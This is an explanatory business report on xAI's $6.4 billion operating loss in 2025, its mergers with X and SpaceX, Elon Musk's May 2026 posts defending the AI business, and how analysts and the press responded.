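# Elon Musk's defense of xAI after its $6.4 billion operating loss and staff departures (May 2026)

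## What are xAI, X and SpaceX, and how did they become one company?

xAI is the artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk founded in 2023, best known for its chatbot Grok. Since February 2026 it has belonged to SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, along with X, the social network formerly named Twitter. On 20 May 2026 SpaceX published its prospectus, the document a company must file before it sells shares to the public, and it put the AI business's operating loss for 2025 at $6.4 billion. More than 50 researchers and engineers had left xAI since February. Musk answered the doubters on X by comparing xAI with SpaceX in its early years, and asked them to judge it in three years' time. The comparison is hard to assess without knowing what the AI business contains, since a good part of it is a social network.

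### Three companies under one owner

SpaceX is the oldest of the three. Musk started it in 2002 with the goal of one day colonizing Mars, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026), and it became a major partner of NASA and the operator of the Starlink satellite internet network. Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and renamed it X the following year. xAI began work in March 2023. Musk started it partly because he disliked OpenAI, the ChatGPT maker he had helped found, according to Condon and O'Brien's *Space-based AI is obviously the only way to scale* (2026).

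Two mergers followed, both paid for in shares. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus dated 1 June, gives the terms. On 28 March 2025 xAI took over X, and each X share became 2.776 xAI shares. On 2 February 2026 SpaceX took over xAI and gave 0.1433 of its own shares for each xAI share, though eligible people working for xAI could choose $75.46 in cash instead. SpaceX then split each common share into five in May. An X share held since the start of 2025 would by then have become almost two SpaceX shares.

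The companies did not disclose a price in February. Gerut (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*, gave the $1.25 trillion figure that most outlets used for the combined company. Asplund (2026), in *Why SpaceX acquired xAI*, put xAI at $250 billion of that, which leaves $1 trillion for SpaceX. Neither valuation came from public trading. The $75.46 was the price per share in xAI's last funding round, a $20 billion raise that Asplund dates to January 2026, so SpaceX bought xAI at the valuation xAI's investors had just set.

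Tesla, Musk's car company, had recently announced a $2 billion investment in xAI, and that stake shows how the exchange worked. At $75.46 a share, $2 billion buys about 26.5 million xAI shares. Multiplying that by 0.1433 and then by five gives about 19.0 million SpaceX shares, and SpaceX lists Tesla as the owner of 18,990,195.

Musk controlled both the buyer and the seller in both deals. He held a majority of the votes in SpaceX, xAI and X throughout, and in May 2026 he still had 85.1% of the votes at SpaceX. On 6 May he announced that xAI would cease to exist as a separate company and become "SpaceXAI, the AI products from SpaceX", as quoted in China Daily's *Musk says xAI to no longer operate as separate company* (2026). xAI's account on X took the new name on 6 July, according to Engadget's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026). SpaceX's shares had started trading in June and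 closed at $161, which valued the combined company at $2.1 trillion.

### What the company sells

SpaceX divides its accounts into three segments.

| Segment | What it sells | Revenue in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Space | Rocket launches for companies and governments; crew and cargo flights for NASA | $4.1 billion |
| Connectivity | Starlink internet subscriptions and receiver kits; contracts with businesses, governments and mobile operators | $11.4 billion |
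| AI | Advertising and subscriptions on X; Grok subscriptions; licenses to X's data; access to Grok for developers | $3.2 billion |

The AI segment covers xAI, X and the data centers. Advertising brought in $1.8 billion in 2025, more than half of the segment's revenue. The rest came from subscriptions, from firms that pay to search and analyze posts on X, and from developers who pay by usage to build Grok into their own software. SpaceX estimates that about 550 million people used X or Grok in March 2026, and 117 million of them used Grok's features.

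AI products brought in only a small part of the revenue, though the exact share is hard to determine. Dataconomy's *Analysts label SpaceX xAI merger as an instant bailout* (2026) cited leaked internal documents that put xAI's revenue at $107 million in the quarter to September 2025. That figure almost certainly excludes X, because X earned too much from advertising alone. The AI segment as a whole averaged $800 million a quarter that year.

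In spring 2026 the segment also began offering other companies computing capacity in its data centers. xAI had built two large sites in and around Memphis, Colossus and Colossus II, to train and run Grok. SpaceX agreed in April to provide some of their capacity to Cursor, which makes coding tools, and in May to rent some to Anthropic, one of Grok's main competitors. The 2025 figures don't include any money from these agreements.

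### The prospectus and its terms

A company that wants to sell shares on a US stock exchange must first file a registration statement, Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Its main part, the prospectus, describes the company's business, risks and finances so that investors can decide whether to buy. SpaceX filed a confidential draft on 1 April and published the document on 20 May. Via Satellite's *SpaceX's IPO Filing Gives First Look Into Company's Financials* (2026) called this the public's "first real look" at the company's finances.

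X had published no accounts since Musk took Twitter off the stock market, and xAI had never published any, so outsiders had relied on leaks and estimates. The prospectus contains annual accounts for 2023 to 2025. The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers audited them, which means it tested the evidence behind the figures and gave an opinion on whether they were fairly stated.

Reading those accounts takes a few terms:

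- **Compute** is the computing capacity that a company uses to train and run AI models: chips, networking, storage and power.
- **Capital expenditure** is money spent on lasting assets such as servers and buildings.
- **Depreciation** is the share of an asset's purchase price that a company charges as a cost in each period of use.
- An **operating loss** is the amount by which the costs of running a business, depreciation included, exceed its revenue, before interest and tax.

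If a firm buys a server for $100 and uses it for five years, it records $100 of capital expenditure in the first year and $20 of depreciation in each of the five years. If customers pay $30 a year for the server's compute, and power and staff cost $25 a year, the firm makes an operating loss of $15 each year (30 − 25 − 20). But its cash falls by $95 in the first year and rises by $5 in each of the next four. A company that is buying servers quickly will therefore spend much more cash than it reports as an operating loss, and will still be recording depreciation on those servers years later. SpaceX depreciates its servers over five to six years and its data-center infrastructure over 20 to 25.

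Because Musk controlled all three companies before the mergers, accounting rules treat the deals as a reorganization of companies under common control. SpaceX added xAI and X to its accounts at their existing book values, so xAI's $250 billion valuation does not appear among its assets. SpaceX also restated earlier years as if the three had always been one company, so its accounts include the AI segment's 2025 loss even though it did not own the business until February 2026.

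SpaceX does not report separate accounts for xAI and X, so outsiders cannot tell exactly how much Grok lost or how much the social network earned. Some investors wanted more detail. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* reported that SOC Investment Group, a shareholder-advocacy organization, was waiting for the SEC's comments on the filing to learn whether the regulator had asked about impairment, the write-down a company must take when an asset is worth less than its value on the books.

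### Why Musk combined them

Musk explained the merger as a response to AI's demand for electricity. In a SpaceX website memo quoted in Mogensen's *Elon Musk fuses SpaceX with xAI*, he argued that Earth's power supplies could not meet that demand "even in the near term" without hardship for communities and the environment. Solar panels in the right orbit receive almost constant sunlight. SpaceX would launch data centers into orbit, Starlink would carry their traffic, and xAI would supply the models. Musk estimated that within two to three years "the lowest cost way to generate AI compute will be in space".

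By the Friday before the merger, SpaceX had already applied to the US communications regulator for permission to launch up to a million of the satellites, according to SatNews' *xAI joins SpaceX to Accelerate Humanity's Future* (2026). Google also has a research project on solar-powered satellites with AI chips. But Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the Associated Press that he would be surprised if data centers moved from land to low orbit.

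The difficulty is the scale of Musk's target, 100 gigawatts of new compute a year, which is about a hundred times the combined capacity of Colossus and Colossus II. SpaceX calculates that, at 100 kilowatts per metric ton of satellite, this would require putting about a million tons into orbit annually. That is about 450 times the 2,213 tons it launched in 2025. SpaceX plans to use Starship, which is designed to carry 100 tons at first, so it would need about 27 launches a day. By the end of May 2026, Starship had made 12 test flights but had not begun delivering payloads to orbit. SpaceX expected to start deploying the computing satellites in 2028 at the earliest.

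Sceptics of the merger pointed to xAI's finances. Bloomberg Government's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) described a company with billions of dollars in debt, well-funded rivals and scant revenue. The Next Web's *SpaceX and xAI* called the deal "a bailout with a fancy label". The leaked documents showed that xAI had used up $7.8 billion in cash in the first nine months of 2025, almost $0.9 billion a month.

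The audited accounts support much of this. SpaceX had an operating loss of $2.6 billion in 2025, but without the AI segment it would have made an operating profit of about $3.8 billion. The AI segment's capital expenditure that year was $12.7 billion, four times its revenue and more than the rocket and satellite businesses spent combined. xAI's borrowing was also expensive, with about $3 billion of notes outstanding at 12.5% interest. SpaceX had invested in xAI before the merger. The share tables in the prospectus imply that it held about 55 million xAI preferred shares, which cost $2 billion at their issue price.

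Tesla paid xAI and X only about $6 million in 2025, and the AI segment's $3.2 billion in revenue excludes anything SpaceX paid, because a group does not count sales between its own companies. These figures weaken one of the sceptics' points, Bloomberg Government's claim that much of the revenue at xAI and X came from Musk's other businesses.

"Rescue" may also be too strong a word for February 2026, when xAI had just raised $20 billion, enough to last nearly two years at its 2025 rate of cash use. But the AI segment's capital expenditure reached $7.7 billion in the first three months of 2026, and at that pace $20 billion would cover less than eight months. xAI had enough money for the near term, but it would soon have needed a richer owner or another very large funding round to keep up its plans. The orbital plan doesn't fully explain the merger either, since xAI could have bought launches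 from SpaceX as a customer. The two accounts are compatible, because xAI needed money immediately for its data centers on Earth, and the plan to put others in orbit gave investors a reason to think a rocket company should provide it.

The merger also benefited xAI's backers, who, as Asplund points out, exchanged shares that were hard to sell for shares in a company about to go public. The benefit to SpaceX's own investors was less clear. Axios' *SpaceX deal for xAI puts Elon Musk to the test* quotes Michael Sobel of the investment firm Scenic Management, who said they would have been "super stoked" about a listing of SpaceX alone, but that a combination of companies left them mostly trusting Musk but hesitant. The article also describes the precedent critics had in mind, Tesla's $2.6 billion purchase in 2016 of SolarCity, Musk's heavily indebted solar-panel business. Musk justified that purchase,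 too, with a distant goal, "solving the sustainable energy problem". The purchase drew legal scrutiny, and ten years later solar power is a minor part of Tesla's business.

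## What did Musk say in May 2026, and how was it received?

Musk's defense of xAI consists of two short posts on X from Tuesday 26 May 2026, six days after SpaceX published its prospectus. He was replying to a supporter, Peter Diamandis, the executive chairman of XPRIZE, which runs prize competitions for new technology. Diamandis had said that Musk didn't need the best AI model as long as he controlled the best hardware, which gave Musk an easy way to avoid arguing about Grok. Musk agreed but still promised a great model.

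### The exchange with Diamandis

Diamandis gave two reasons, which the host of a pro-Musk investors' video read out, according to the transcript in FindTube's *Elon Musk Doubled Down On This Massive Bet*. The first was that Nvidia is the most valuable company on Earth, although its own AI models aren't the most popular. The second was that "the hyperscaler play works". Hyperscalers are companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google that rent out computing power on a very large scale.

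The argument fit SpaceX's decision earlier in May to lease capacity in its Memphis data centers to Anthropic. Several journalists had concluded from the lease that Musk was leaving the race to build the best model. On 7 May, Fortune (2026) described it as the start of his transition to "being the landlord of AI". The trade publication DIGITIMES reported that he had abandoned competition at the frontier. A week after Fortune's article, Krietzberg (2026), in *Hey Grok, Is Elon Giving Up on A.I.?*, wrote that the lease raised questions about Grok's future and xAI's founding mission. Diamandis saw a sound strategy in the same facts.

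His Nvidia example is the weaker of the two. Nvidia designs chips that nearly every AI company wants, and SpaceX is one of its customers, with roughly 220,000 Nvidia processors at the first Colossus site alone. SpaceX buys chips, houses them and rents them out, so its business is much more like a hyperscaler's than like Nvidia's.

Musk's first post began, "What you say is true, but nonetheless our AI will be great." He said it "remains to be seen" whether it would be the best, but that he would never give up. The American Bazaar (2026) quotes the rest of the post, in which Musk said that "Space(XAI)", as he spelled it, was only three years old, "half the age of Anthropic and quarter the age of OpenAI". He ended, "Let's see where things stand 3 years from now."

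Musk then added a second post, which IBTimes UK's *'xAI Is Half The Age Of Anthropic, OpenAI Is Four Times Older'* quotes most fully. "SpaceX had achieved nothing of note after 3 years," he wrote, adding that after six years and three failed launches in a row, people had written it off as dead. He continued, "But you may have noticed that things are different now."

Both outlets misreported part of the story. IBTimes UK reported that Musk had called SpaceX three years old, when he meant xAI. The American Bazaar presented the posts as a response to criticism that compared Grok unfavorably with ChatGPT and Claude, missing that Diamandis was on Musk's side. It also said Musk cited Starlink's more than 10 million users, but neither post mentions them.

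### What he conceded and what he promised

Musk made a mild concession when he said, "What you say is true." Diamandis's advice makes sense only if somebody else has the best model, and Musk did not dispute that. The host of the investors' video also took this as a concession, telling viewers Musk had agreed that xAI did not yet have the best model.

He went much further in the following months. On 9 July, *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (Zimmermann, 2026) reported that Musk said he "was clearly wrong" about Anthropic and that no company had released a model as good as its Mythos and Fable. In mid-August SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, and Musk addressed Cursor's staff for the first time. He told them xAI had "fallen behind", according to five anonymous insiders who spoke to the technology publication The Information. *Not ‘Used to Losing’* (Pearl,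 2026) retells their account.

In November, three people familiar with the matter told the New York Times that Musk had said something similar to SpaceX's employees. According to *Musk Admits SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (Faisal, 2026), which summarizes that report, Musk told staff that the money each chip earned mattered more than benchmark scores, and that companies unable to cover the cost of their chips could go bankrupt. If the account is right, he had moved much closer to Diamandis's view in six months.

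The promise in Musk's May posts is harder to check, because "great" is not a specific standard and he can keep a vow never to give up for as long as he is willing to spend. The posts are more informative in what they don't promise, since they leave open whether xAI's AI would ever be the best. Shibu's *Elon Musk Has an Optimistic Message for xAI Staff*, citing Business Insider's reporting, describes an earlier all-hands meeting where Musk told employees that they could beat their competitors and lead the market if the company survived the next two to three years.

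By 13 August, Musk had dropped that caution and was predicting that Grok 4.7, due within a month, would "exceed all current models", according to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026).

### The argument from age

The ages are the one part of the posts that a reader can check with a calendar.

| Company | Started | Age in May 2026 | Age that Musk's fractions imply |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | March 2023 | about 3 years | 3 years |
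| Anthropic | 2021 | about 5 years | 6 years |
| OpenAI | 2015 | about 10 years | 12 years |

xAI was therefore about three fifths of Anthropic's age and three tenths of OpenAI's. Counting from its public launch helps Musk a little. Pastis (2023), in *Elon Musk once said ‘with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon.’*, reported the announcement on 12 July 2023, so on that count xAI hadn't quite turned three. Musk rounded in his own favor both times, but the errors are small, and xAI really is the youngest of the three.

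The inference he drew from the ages is more doubtful. People make allowances for a young company because it has had little time to raise money, hire and build, but xAI raised money very early. In October 2024, when xAI was about a year and a half old, Fortune (2024) reported that it had already raised $6 billion that year at a valuation of $24 billion and was in talks for a new round at about $40 billion. xAI also built the first Colossus site that year. Its age does matter in one respect, because by May 2026 its people had had little time to gain experience together, although a company that loses many of its researchers also loses some of that experience.

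### The analogy and the deadline

The second post cites SpaceX's early years as an example of a Musk company that outsiders gave up on too soon. The three failures were launches of Falcon 1, SpaceX's first rocket. As evidence about xAI, the example shows only that such judgments can be wrong. Musk named no feature that Grok and Falcon 1 have in common.

The deadline falls at the end of May 2029, when xAI will be six. Musk had just said Anthropic was six, so he was in effect asking critics to wait until xAI was as old as its rival is now. By then, Anthropic will have had three more years as well. Anthropic's lease is also scheduled to end that month, according to the prospectus passage quoted by Willison (2026), though either side can leave on 90 days' notice.

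Musk didn't say what he would count as success by then. xAI could succeed by one measure, such as revenue, profit, benchmark scores or the number of paying users, and fail by another. The date also seems odd given his comparison to SpaceX. By his account, people had written SpaceX off as dead when it was six years old, so a strict parallel would justify waiting longer than three years.

### Where the loss and the departures come in

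Neither post mentions money or staff. The news agency AFP linked Musk's words to the operating loss and the departures in a 28 May report, which newspapers in several countries printed. The Kenyan newspaper The Standard published its version as *Musk defends AI ambitions as IPO reveals trouble*.

AFP's first paragraph describes Musk as "pushing back against mounting doubts" after the news that SpaceX was renting its data centers to a rival. The report then covers the terms of the lease, the gas turbines at the Memphis site, the operating loss, the departures, and the sexual deepfakes that Grok had produced, which led to official investigations. AFP quotes Musk's appeal for patience after these topics, under the subheading "Rocky years ahead".

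The facts in AFP's report are accurate as far as they can be checked against the prospectus. AFP did not write that Musk had responded to the loss, but readers will probably assume he had because the report presents the loss, the departures and his appeal in that order. Musk had addressed two of the problems AFP listed. He had posted separately that the Anthropic lease was short-term and that "we might need it back at some point", and in March he had said he was rebuilding xAI "from the foundations up".

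AFP also joined lines from the two posts and reversed their order. In its version, Musk says that SpaceX had achieved nothing after three years and that people considered it dead after six, then immediately adds that we should see where things stand in three years. Musk had attached that deadline to the comparison with Anthropic and OpenAI, and brought up SpaceX afterwards. AFP's version makes the deadline look like a forecast based on SpaceX's history, when it was closer to a request for a fair comparison between companies of different ages.

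Musk didn't mention the loss, but he may not have been avoiding the subject, since Diamandis hadn't asked about it. In the posts, he neither argued that the spending would pay off nor explained why so many people had left.

### The doubts that came first

Much of the criticism now appearing alongside the posts predates them. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026), published the day after the prospectus, called SpaceX "wildly unprofitable" and argued that the share sale depended on hopes of growth and on "investor servility to Musk". The AI segment brought in $818 million in the first quarter of 2026, about a third less than Twitter alone did in the quarter before Musk took it over. Axios did count the lease to Anthropic among a few "green shoots".

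On the same day, Ars Technica's *As Grok flounders, SpaceX bets future on beating Big Tech at AI* (2026) pointed out that SpaceX's prospectus described its established rocket and satellite business as supporting its new AI business, even though potential AI customers generally preferred models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

A day later, *Grok Could Undermine SpaceX IPO* (2026), from the investment site 24/7 Wall St., warned prospective shareholders that Grok was missing from the top 25 in Apple's App Store and that Musk "won't give up on Grok". Four days after that, Musk cited this persistence as a reason for confidence.

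### Hoffman and LeCun in June

Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, gave the harshest verdict in a podcast interview recorded on 17 June, two days after the news that SpaceX would buy Cursor. "SpaceX isn't an AI company," he said. He said it was using its high share price to buy AI businesses, and described this as trying to "buy your way into relevance". He called xAI's work on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, "a complete train wreck".

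Lichtenberg (2026), in *Reid Hoffman says SpaceX ‘isn’t an AI company’*, put the phrase "complete train wreck" in a headline as Hoffman's own. The transcript in Masters of Scale's *Reid Hoffman says the AI race is not a cage match* shows that Hoffman attributed it to Musk, saying "As Elon himself has described, it's a complete train wreck". Hoffman may have been paraphrasing Musk's much milder admission in March that xAI had been badly built the first time. In the transcript, Hoffman also said it was "TBD — watch this space" whether SpaceX could assemble a real AI company from its purchases, a qualification that Lichtenberg's article leaves out.

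Hoffman invests in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and he sat on the board of Microsoft, a partner of OpenAI. Lichtenberg noted his vested interest. Hoffman had also criticized Musk before this episode. Jones (2025), in *Reid Hoffman*, quoted him as saying that Musk had a "complete lack of credibility" in his lawsuit against OpenAI. Hoffman could still be right about xAI, since all its other founders had left and Musk himself had said that he was starting again. But when Hoffman said that Cursor "seems to be fading", he was judging a competitor to the coding products of the two companies he invests in.

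At about the same time, Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told CNBC that xAI was "kind of a failure" and would not be able to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic at the frontier, as quoted in The Next Web's *The ‘godfather of AI’ called xAI a failure*. He attributed this to the loss of the founding team. Techzine also quotes him as saying that Musk's treatment of those people had made it "very, very difficult" to hire top researchers.

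LeCun also has a commercial interest. His start-up, AMI Labs, has raised about $1 billion on the premise that the leading labs are taking the wrong approach. In the same interview, he warned of a "big bubble explosion" unless those labs raised their prices, so his pessimism extends well beyond xAI. But he praised SpaceX's work as excellent, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克做不好AI，但马斯克已超越AI* (2026), a Chinese column whose title means roughly "Musk can't do AI well, but he has already gone beyond AI". The column also contrasts Musk's failure in software with his success in hardware.

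Hoffman was answering a podcast host's question about SpaceX's AI strategy after the share sale, and LeCun was complaining about staffing, so neither was responding to Musk's posts of 26 May. Their comments are still relevant to Musk's defense because both treated the departures, which Musk hadn't mentioned, as the main evidence against him.

### Those who took Musk's side

Even Musk's supporters acknowledged problems at xAI. The guest on the investors' video, an economist and investor, said that Grok was "totally behind" Anthropic and that xAI's lack of a product team was "a total joke". He said he had kept such opinions to himself because he was afraid of Musk's fans. Musk's followers may therefore think less of Grok than their public enthusiasm suggests.

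He still expected Musk to win. He thought Anthropic's lead came less from its underlying model than from its "scaffolding", the prompts, tools and product design that turn a model into something useful. He argued that Cursor was the best scaffolding company in the world and had lacked only a strong model of its own and enough compute, both of which SpaceX could supply. He predicted that SpaceX would reach Anthropic's current position within about three months and probably would not need Musk's three years.

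The forecast proved more accurate than a skeptic would have guessed. On 8 July, SpaceX and Cursor introduced Grok 4.5 together. Peers's *SpaceX Makes AI Advances, With a Little Help From Cursor* opened with a surprised "How about that?" and conceded that the AI unit was releasing products of value to businesses. In May, Axios had found little to admire beyond Starlink and the Anthropic contract, but in August it wrote that Musk had returned to AI's top ranks, "defying early obituaries". Grok 4.6 had scored about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Max and just behind Anthropic's Fable 5 Max on one widely followed index.

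Not everyone Axios interviewed accepted the word "comeback". John Belton, a portfolio manager at Gabelli Funds, said of SpaceX and Meta that he "wouldn't say they've caught up to OpenAI or Anthropic". Musk's remarks to Cursor's staff a few days later were consistent with Belton's view. The Signal, a newsletter, asked readers to set aside their opinion of Musk and look at what SpaceX was building, which it thought they would find "a lot harder to dismiss". It made that case while recounting how all eleven researchers who had started xAI with Musk came to leave.

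### A columnist against the vow

Douglas McIntyre, the editor in chief of 24/7 Wall St., continued the site's criticism through the summer. In *Grok Was Always Going To Cripple SpaceX*, published on 23 June, McIntyre (2026) compared the AI segment's 2025 loss with its revenue and concluded that xAI was always going to make all of SpaceX fail. He wrote, two weeks before Grok 4.5 was released, that Grok had "already lost its chance to compete".

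McIntyre's column of 31 August, *Musk Loses The AI Race*, comes closest to a direct reply to the May posts. He argued that, for shareholders, Musk's problem "is that he won't give up". He wrote that SpaceX had put $15.8 billion into AI in the latest quarter, that its rivals were spending hundreds of billions, and that Musk was risking the balance sheet on a dream that was "almost certainly a failure". This is a real objection to the vow, because a founder who persists with a small rocket spends relatively little, and spends his own money, while other shareholders bear much of the cost of spending $15.8 billion a quarter.

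The column's verdict is stronger than its evidence supports. McIntyre relied on App Store rankings, which cover consumers, and on a general impression that xAI rarely wins large business customers. He did not discuss the rental income. He also presented a secondhand report as a direct quotation from Musk, "I'm not used to losing". Pearl gives "he wasn't used to losing" as The Information's summary of what Musk told the Cursor staff. On 8 October the same site published a different assessment, *SpaceX Built an AI Business. Its Best Customers Are Grok's Competitors*, in which Lange (2026) found that the "landlord strategy" was bringing in billions and asked how long Google and Anthropic would keep paying rent.

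Musk's friends and critics disagreed less about the facts than their tone suggests. Diamandis called the business a hyperscaler. Hoffman called it "a premium-priced CoreWeave", comparing it to a company that rents out AI data centers, and said that this "is not an AI company". Both were describing a firm whose data centers were worth more to customers than its models, but they disagreed about whether that was good enough. Musk had set himself a harder goal, because he wanted a great model as well.

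### The share sale of June 2026

SpaceX sold its shares to the public on 12 June, less than three weeks after the posts. CBS News' *SpaceX shares soar following record-breaking $75 billion IPO* reports that the sale was the largest in history and that trading opened at $150. The sale valued the company at $1.77 trillion, near the bottom of the $1.75 trillion to $2 trillion range that newspapers had reported in May. The shares closed their first day at $161, which valued the company at $2.1 trillion. These figures imply that buyers in the offering paid about $135 a share and had gained nearly a fifth by the close.

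This could be read as a sign of confidence in Musk's AI plans, and SpaceX had encouraged investors to see it that way. Its prospectus put the company's potential market at $28.5 trillion a year, $26.5 trillion of it in AI. Keith Snyder of the research firm CFRA, interviewed in *Top analyst* (Osmonbekov, 2026), attributed 71% of SpaceX's value to xAI, which would mean buyers were paying mostly for AI.

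But the market priced the three businesses together, so valuing any one of them requires assumptions about the other two. The table divides a market value of $2 trillion, roughly SpaceX's when Snyder spoke, under three different assumptions.

| Assumption | Rockets and Starlink | AI segment |
|---|---|---|
| The parts keep their proportions from the February merger | $1.6 trillion | $0.4 trillion |
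| Rockets and Starlink are still worth $1 trillion, as in February | $1.0 trillion | $1.0 trillion |
| AI makes up 71%, as Snyder estimates | $0.6 trillion | $1.4 trillion |

The market price is consistent with every row. Snyder's 71% is also less favorable than it sounds. He told Osmonbekov that he could approach $2 trillion only by assuming "almost comical growth for AI", and that even then he fell short. The figure is best understood as the share that AI would have to contribute for the price to make sense. It doesn't measure what buyers believed, and Snyder said he hoped most of them had given the AI projections no weight.

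Even a high valuation of the AI segment wouldn't show that investors believe in Grok, because the segment also includes X and the data centers. Anthropic's rent of $1.25 billion a month comes to $15 billion a year, almost five times the segment's 2025 revenue. An investor could expect Grok to fail and still pay a good price for that income. Snyder himself called the business a "glorified Amazon Web Services" (Amazon's cloud division) and worried about what would happen if Grok did not improve.

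The $75 billion sale also covered only a little over 4% of SpaceX at its $1.77 trillion valuation, so a fairly small group of eager buyers could set the price for the whole company. People who wanted only the rockets and Starlink could not buy them separately. Some buyers were surely betting on Musk himself, whichever of his projects succeeded.

The shares then moved too sharply for any single judgment about xAI to explain, since Grok did not become much better or worse in that time. According to the Chinese column of 23 June, SpaceX's market value had briefly passed $3 trillion, which would be about $230 a share, but by that day the price was falling fast. Headlines on Fortune's *SpaceX* page put the drop in Musk's net worth at $240 billion on 23 June, and a day later described him as having been the world's first trillionaire for 12 days.

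McIntyre reports that the shares collapsed again in mid-August, partly recovered, and then stayed flat to the end of the month. He thought it very likely that Musk's AI spending was holding them down. The timing does little to support this, because the collapse came within days of Axios' article on Musk's comeback, when Grok's reputation was the best it had been all year. SpaceX also completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor that week, and investors may have disliked the cost.

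## What does the $6.4 billion loss consist of?

The loss comes mainly from the cost of training Grok, most of which is for computers. About a fifth of the loss has little to do with AI and dates from Musk's purchase of Twitter. The $6.4 billion figure excludes interest, which would bring the total to about $8 billion. It is also less than half the cash the AI segment used in 2025.

### The accounts for 2023 to 2025

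The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from the segment accounts in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1* (2026). Cost of revenue covers running X and serving Grok to users, including data centers, payment fees and the money X pays to people who post popular content.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 2,961 | 2,620 | 3,201 |
| Cost of revenue | 1,655 | 1,687 | 2,178 |
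| Research and development | 186 | 1,176 | 5,064 |
| Selling, general and administrative | 1,081 | 1,105 | 1,827 |
| Restructuring | 237 | 213 | 487 |
| Impairment | 3,775 | – | – |
| **Operating loss** | **3,973** | **1,561** | **6,355** |

The loss grew by $4,794 million between 2024 and 2025. Research and development costs rose by $3,888 million, equal to 81% of that growth. Other costs rose by $1,487 million, and $581 million of extra revenue offset part of the increase.

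Nearly all of the loss in the 2023 column, which came before the business spent much on AI, was a write-down of the Twitter brand. After Musk bought Twitter, the company's books listed the name as an asset with an indefinite life. He renamed the network X in July 2023, and the company wrote $3,775 million off the brand's value. The write-down used no cash. Without it, the segment would have lost $198 million in 2023. Without the restructuring costs as well, it would have made an operating profit of $39 million.

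Without the write-down, the loss grew from $0.2 billion to $1.6 billion to $6.4 billion in two years. The business got worse in 2024, though it appears to have improved in the table's totals because they include the write-down. Revenue fell that year because X lost advertisers, and xAI's research costs rose sixfold.

Another large write-down remains possible. At the end of 2025, the AI segment had $11.3 billion of goodwill, the part of a purchase price that exceeds the value of the assets a buyer can identify. SpaceX tests its goodwill every year and found no impairment in 2023, 2024 or 2025.

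### Research and development

SpaceX describes the segment's research and development as mainly the training of Grok and the building of new AI products. The costs include cloud computing, staff pay, power generation and the depreciation of processors. The prospectus divides the 2025 increase into three parts:

| Part of the increase | $ million |
|---|---|
| Depreciation of GPUs, the processors that train and run AI models | 1,673 |
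| Cloud computing and other infrastructure | 1,440 |
| Staff pay and allocated overhead | 775 |

Computing, on xAI's own and rented machines, therefore accounts for four fifths of the increase in research costs and about two thirds of the increase in the segment's total loss.

xAI can stop paying for rented cloud computers when the contract allows, but it will record depreciation on a processor it owns for five or six years, whether or not anyone is using Grok. By building its own data centers so quickly, it committed itself to several years of costs.

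Research and development doesn't account for the whole loss. Without it, the segment would still have lost $1,291 million in 2025, and even that is a low estimate, because Grok would have had few subscribers without research. A defender of Musk could fairly argue that the research spending is an investment. SpaceX charges most of the cost of training a model to the period in which the training happens, even if the model earns money later, so a company that trains much larger models every year will look worse than one that has stopped.

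Selling, general and administrative costs rose by $722 million. Staff pay made up $519 million of the increase, and legal expenses another $189 million.

Much of the extra pay was in shares. The segment's share-based pay rose from $16 million in 2024 to $1,063 million in 2025. This kind of pay costs existing owners by shrinking their percentage of the company, but it doesn't use cash.

### What Musk's purchase of Twitter still costs

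The whole $487 million restructuring charge comes from Twitter. Musk dismissed a large part of the company's workforce after he took over in 2022, and settlements with former employees more than doubled the charge in 2025.

The loss also includes amortization, which works like depreciation but applies to assets without physical form. The purchase of Twitter put its user base, advertiser relationships and technology on the books as assets, and the company counts part of their value as an expense each year. SpaceX reports $786 million of this amortization for the whole group in 2025, and its list of the assets suggests that nearly all of it comes from Twitter.

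Restructuring and amortization together come to $1,273 million, a fifth of the operating loss. Without research spending, xAI's loss would have been almost exactly that amount. X and sales of Grok therefore roughly broke even in 2025, excluding research and the costs left over from the takeover.

These inherited costs are shrinking. The technology that came with Twitter was nearly fully amortized by the end of 2025, and SpaceX's scheduled amortization for 2026 is $452 million. In the first quarter of 2026, restructuring produced a gain of $11 million because the company lowered its estimate of what it would pay former employees. An estimate of what Grok costs should exclude these items, but the settlements still matter to shareholders because they cost the company money.

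### Revenue and two misread figures

The accounts divide the segment's revenue into advertising and "AI Solutions & Infrastructure". The second name is misleading because the category includes X subscriptions and X data licenses as well as Grok subscriptions and developers' payments for Grok access.

| $ million | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | 2,323 | 1,728 | 1,844 |
| AI Solutions & Infrastructure | 638 | 892 | 1,357 |

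Some press reports confuse increases in revenue with total revenue. *xAI burned $6.4B last year* (2026) describes AI solutions and infrastructure revenue as "totaling $465 million" and adds that another $116 million came from advertising. Both numbers are increases over 2024. Together they make up the $581 million growth in the segment's revenue, which totaled $3,201 million. A reader who takes them for totals will think advertising was a minor source of income, when it brought in 58% of the segment's revenue.

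Advertising grew by 7% in 2025 but was still a fifth below its 2023 level. The other category grew by 52% and made up 7.3% of SpaceX's total revenue. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* gives 6.7%.

The $1,357 million includes Grok's revenue. SpaceX states that substantially all of the segment's revenue in 2023 and 2024 came from X, so Grok must have had almost no revenue at the start of 2025. During the year, combined revenue from X and Grok subscriptions rose by $365 million, data licensing revenue rose by $88 million, and the rest of the category grew by only about $12 million. Unless X's own subscription revenue fell, Grok earned at most around $400 million in 2025.

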